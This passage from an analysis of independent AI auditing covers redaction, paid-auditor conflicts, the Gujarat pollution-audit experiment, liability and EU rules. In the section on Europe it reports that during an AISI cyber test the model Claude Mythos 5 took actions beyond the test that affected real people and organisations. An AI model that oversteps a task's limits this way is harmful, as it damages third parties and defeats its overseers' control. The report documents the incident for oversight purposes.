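The November assessment gives them some support. A company may redact information that could speed up competitors because it is commercially valuable, or because publishing it could make AI more dangerous by accelerating the race. Outsiders can't tell which motive decided a given redaction. Auditors can leak secrets too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March, and that attackers probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

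Cotra proposes publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can draw their own conclusions and notice if an evaluator is too friendly to the company. The November assessment fell well short of that. When publication is unsafe, Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and in some cases to a regulator. It would also help if someone who works for neither the company nor the evaluator approved each redaction.

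Chiodo's demand that auditors have access to staff, not just documents, is the easiest to meet. An evaluator who works in the building can ask an engineer why a log is missing. But he also wants the audit team to match every role on the development team, because people can't audit work they don't understand. Six people can't do this at a company of Anthropic's size. Bringing in specialists for biology or security would fill some of the missing roles, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia for this reason. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes article that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

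The comparison with banks is weakest on the reviewer's power, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and the goodwill of the present management doesn't change that. The yearly audits in Illinois are at least required by law.

### Europe's part

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is the most prominent European evaluator of frontier models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and Anthropic's normal safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

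AISI disclosed the incident in August and has since stopped allowing internet access by default. In October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis, so readers can compare the evaluator's account with the developer's. An outside partner had also built the tests behind Anthropic's four earlier incidents, in which a configuration error connected the models to the internet. Auditors who test dangerous models therefore need to be checked for safety as well as accuracy.

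The EU's main text on outside evaluation is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. For the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", signatories agree to add tests by qualified independent evaluators to their own. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

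Both exceptions leave room for the company's judgement. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second could apply often unless firms such as Apollo Research in London and PRISM Eval in Paris grow. The code also lets each company define how much risk is acceptable, much as platforms influence the criteria for their own audits. The outside evaluations it calls for cover models, which is closer to AAL-1 than to an examination of the whole company.

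Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the company's information isn't enough or when it suspects a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. The appointed experts would therefore have legal backing that METR lacks when it reviews Anthropic.

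## Who pays the auditor and what that does to findings

A company that buys an AI audit usually chooses the auditor, pays the bill and decides whether to hire the same firm again. An auditor that wants to be rehired can follow a sound method and still write a lenient report, by agreeing to a narrow scope, as Desai warns, or by reporting the more favorable of two measures. The European think tank interface points out that companies testing their own general-purpose AI models have great discretion over their methods, which gives them more ways to bias the result. Hired auditors have much the same discretion. Many are also small, which makes them vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

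A simple model shows when softening a report pays. Suppose an honest bad report would lose the auditor its client with probability q, and the client's future work is worth V in profit. If the auditor softens the report instead, someone exposes it with probability c, at a cost of L. An auditor who cares only about money will soften the report if

qV > cL.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an honest report carries a 40% chance of losing the auditor €50,000, an average cost of €20,000. If a softened report has a 1% chance of being exposed, and exposure costs €500,000, softening costs only €5,000 on average and is the cheaper choice. If somebody rechecked one audit in five, and the rechecks caught half of the softened reports they examined, the chance of exposure would rise to 10%. Softening would then cost €50,000 on average, more than reporting honestly.

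### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain highly polluting plants there have had to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

The system already had rules against cheating. An audit firm could work for a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, which was less than it cost to take and analyse the samples at most plants, so some auditors were probably making up their readings.

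Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

| | Ordinary audits | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
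| Repeat checks | None that affected the auditor | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat checks |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of the plants that had ordinary audits, so the researchers could compare both groups' audit results with independent readings.

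The ordinary audits understated pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust and other particles in chimney gases, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of plants just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), while the colleges put only 19% there. A reading in that range shows the plant as compliant without being suspiciously low.

Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in ordinary auditors' reports than in the colleges' reports. The new arrangement cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at their other plants. The improvement therefore didn't come just from better firms joining the scheme.

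About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants under the new arrangement (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many remained above the limit. These plants were the most likely to be penalized if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest AI audits might likewise change little where a bad result carries no penalty, as under New York's bias-audit law.

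The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They doubt that higher fees alone would have done much, since auditors could have kept the extra money without changing their reports. They also warn that the benefits might shrink over time if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

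Their tentative estimate is that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water.

### What would carry over to AI

No one seems to have run an experiment like Gujarat's on AI audits. AI auditors face a similar temptation to please the clients who pay them, but Gujarat's repeat checks worked because pollution is a physical quantity that a second team can measure at the same place with the same technology.

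Some AI audits would suit this approach well. An auditor of the triage aid could keep an exact copy of the version it tested, so a second team could test the same one. Suppose the auditor reports that the tool missed 5% of 2,000 urgent messages, and the second team finds that it missed 9% of 500 new ones. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference, so somebody should investigate. If the second team found 6% instead, chance could easily explain the difference.

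Repeat checks would work much less well for a judgement such as whether a platform has reduced its risks to civic debate. Two honest auditors may disagree about this, so neither answer is a reliable check on the other. Paying auditors for accuracy could even do harm, because they would earn most by guessing what the second team was likely to say. Planting faults for auditors to find would be a better test, though the faults are hard to prepare. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal, in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it.

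Random assignment needs a good supply of qualified auditors. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the sample, and more firms wanted to join the new scheme than it could take. By contrast, three accounting firms carried out most of the EU's first platform audits. If two of them were ineligible because they had recently advised a platform, a regulator could choose only one of the three. Frontier AI companies have even fewer possible auditors, and a new one may need months to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive.

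AI auditors can depend on a company for access even if they take none of its money. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the hope of being invited back can influence an evaluation. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research writes that losing official relationships with AI developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten the organisation's existence. Losing them would be a much greater threat to an evaluator whose main work is testing unreleased models. Paying auditors from a central fund would not solve this problem unless they also had a legal right to access.

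### Reputation and liability

Researchers on financial markets call auditors "gatekeepers" because they can disrupt a client's misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. In theory, a gatekeeper with many clients will protect its reputation, which is worth more than the fee from any one of them. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, a working paper from the European Corporate Governance Institute, asks how well this theory fits AI. She divides AI gatekeepers into three groups:

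| Group | What should keep them honest | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Established auditors and law firms | A reputation built on other work | They may also sell the client advice |
| New specialist firms | The hope of building a reputation | They have little to lose yet, and leniency may win clients |
| Public bodies and publicly accredited firms, such as notified bodies | Accreditation and supervision | Accreditors may check procedures more than results |

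(The last weak point comes from the evidence on accreditation, not from Langenbucher.)

Reputation also works only if customers eventually learn that an auditor was wrong. They would learn this quickly if an auditor passed a bridge that then collapsed, but they might never learn that a hiring tool the auditor certified had unfairly rejected good candidates.

Some finance scholars would add strict liability, under which a gatekeeper pays for certain losses even if it was not careless. Langenbucher thinks this fits AI badly. Terms such as "fairness" have no settled meaning, so courts and insurers could not easily predict who would have to pay. Auditors usually examine only part of a system, while the public may assume they examined all of it. A firm that tested only for bias could then face claims over a security failure. Auditors who fear liability might also demand expensive precautions that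 do little good. Even after the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, neither the United States nor Germany made auditors strictly liable to investors.

Her case is convincing against strict liability but weaker against liability for carelessness. If an auditor promised to test the triage aid on 2,000 messages and used only 200, a court could find it at fault without a theory of fairness.

Auditors' liability for carelessness can still be unpredictable, as the PIP breast implant scandal showed. PIP, a French manufacturer, filled implants with industrial silicone. It had appointed TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, and patients argued that TÜV should have made unannounced inspections or checked the company's invoices. In 2017, the EU's highest court held that the rules of the time imposed no general duty to do either, and left liability to national law. German courts then cleared TÜV,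 while French courts found it negligent for the same conduct. EU rules for medical devices now require unannounced visits. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but Langenbucher thinks this is more likely to cover claims from the companies they certify than claims from people harmed by a bad system.

She proposes better governance and two layers of disclosure instead of strict liability. Auditors would publish their general testing standards and methods, and each client would get a short certificate or score. The public could see what an auditor tests without learning how each client meets the requirements. She acknowledges that auditors would have to give away methods they now sell, and that publication could lock in poor standards too early.

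The first layer would expose an auditor whose tests are too narrow, but not one who runs good tests and then inflates the client's score, as an auditor who depends on that client would. Regulators could address this by adding each auditor's results on repeat checks, which Duflo and colleagues calculated for every auditor in their scheme.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | Main objection |
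|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | A levy or donations, and staff to run the fund | Whoever fills or runs the fund gains influence |
| Assignment by a regulator | Matching auditors to clients, and time for auditors to learn about them | There may be too few qualified auditors without ties to the company |
| Rotation | Each new auditor has to start again | Companies may still be able to drop a harsh auditor early |
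| Disclosure of commercial ties | Some paperwork | The ties remain, and readers can't tell how much they matter |
| Ban on advising and auditing the same client | Companies need two firms | The auditor still depends on the audit fee |
| Liability | Insurance and lawsuits, which raise fees | Courts struggle to judge carelessness without clear standards |

Pooled fees and assignment should be used together. If a fund paid but the company still chose the auditor, auditors would have the same reason to be lenient. If a regulator assigned auditors but let companies bargain over the price, the fee might not cover the work.

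Donations can also create conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that many non-profit evaluators belong to a network that is closely tied to the AI industry and depends on charities in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. A compulsory levy on AI companies would avoid relying on donors, but the companies would probably lobby over its size and who manages it.

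Requiring companies to change auditors periodically protects independence less than it appears to. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, and the EU's ten-year limit for platform auditors did not stop X from replacing its harsh auditor after one audit. A fixed term that the company can't end early would be better. An auditor with three guaranteed years and no chance of renewal has little to gain from pleasing the client, though it might still hope for other work from the client afterwards.

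Banning auditors from advising their clients removes a second source of income that could be larger than the audit fee. ISO/IEC 42006 already has such a ban for certifiers, and the AI Act bars notified bodies from consultancy that could compromise their independence. But Langenbucher notes that the Act's rules do not apply to consultancies that help companies assess themselves. A company that dislikes a strict auditor can often use a consultancy instead, because the Act rarely requires a notified body for the uses on its high-risk list.

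Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but a narrow form can miss obvious conflicts. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, has published conditions for independent evaluations, known as AEF-1. One question on the form is whether evaluation staff work for the AI company or a direct competitor at the same time. Bak-Coleman objects that this misses recent jobs and pending offers. During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet the correct answer was still "no". Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, which went further than this question required. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

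*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, goes beyond disclosure. It would bar AI companies from owning or governing the evaluators who work inside them, doing other significant business with those evaluators, or making their payment depend on the findings. These are sensible minimum conditions, but an evaluator who met them all could still worry about losing access.

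An auditor's ties to a competitor can bias an audit against the company being audited. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman points out that if Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI because of it. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The AI Act is stricter with notified bodies, which must be independent of the provider's competitors as well as the provider.
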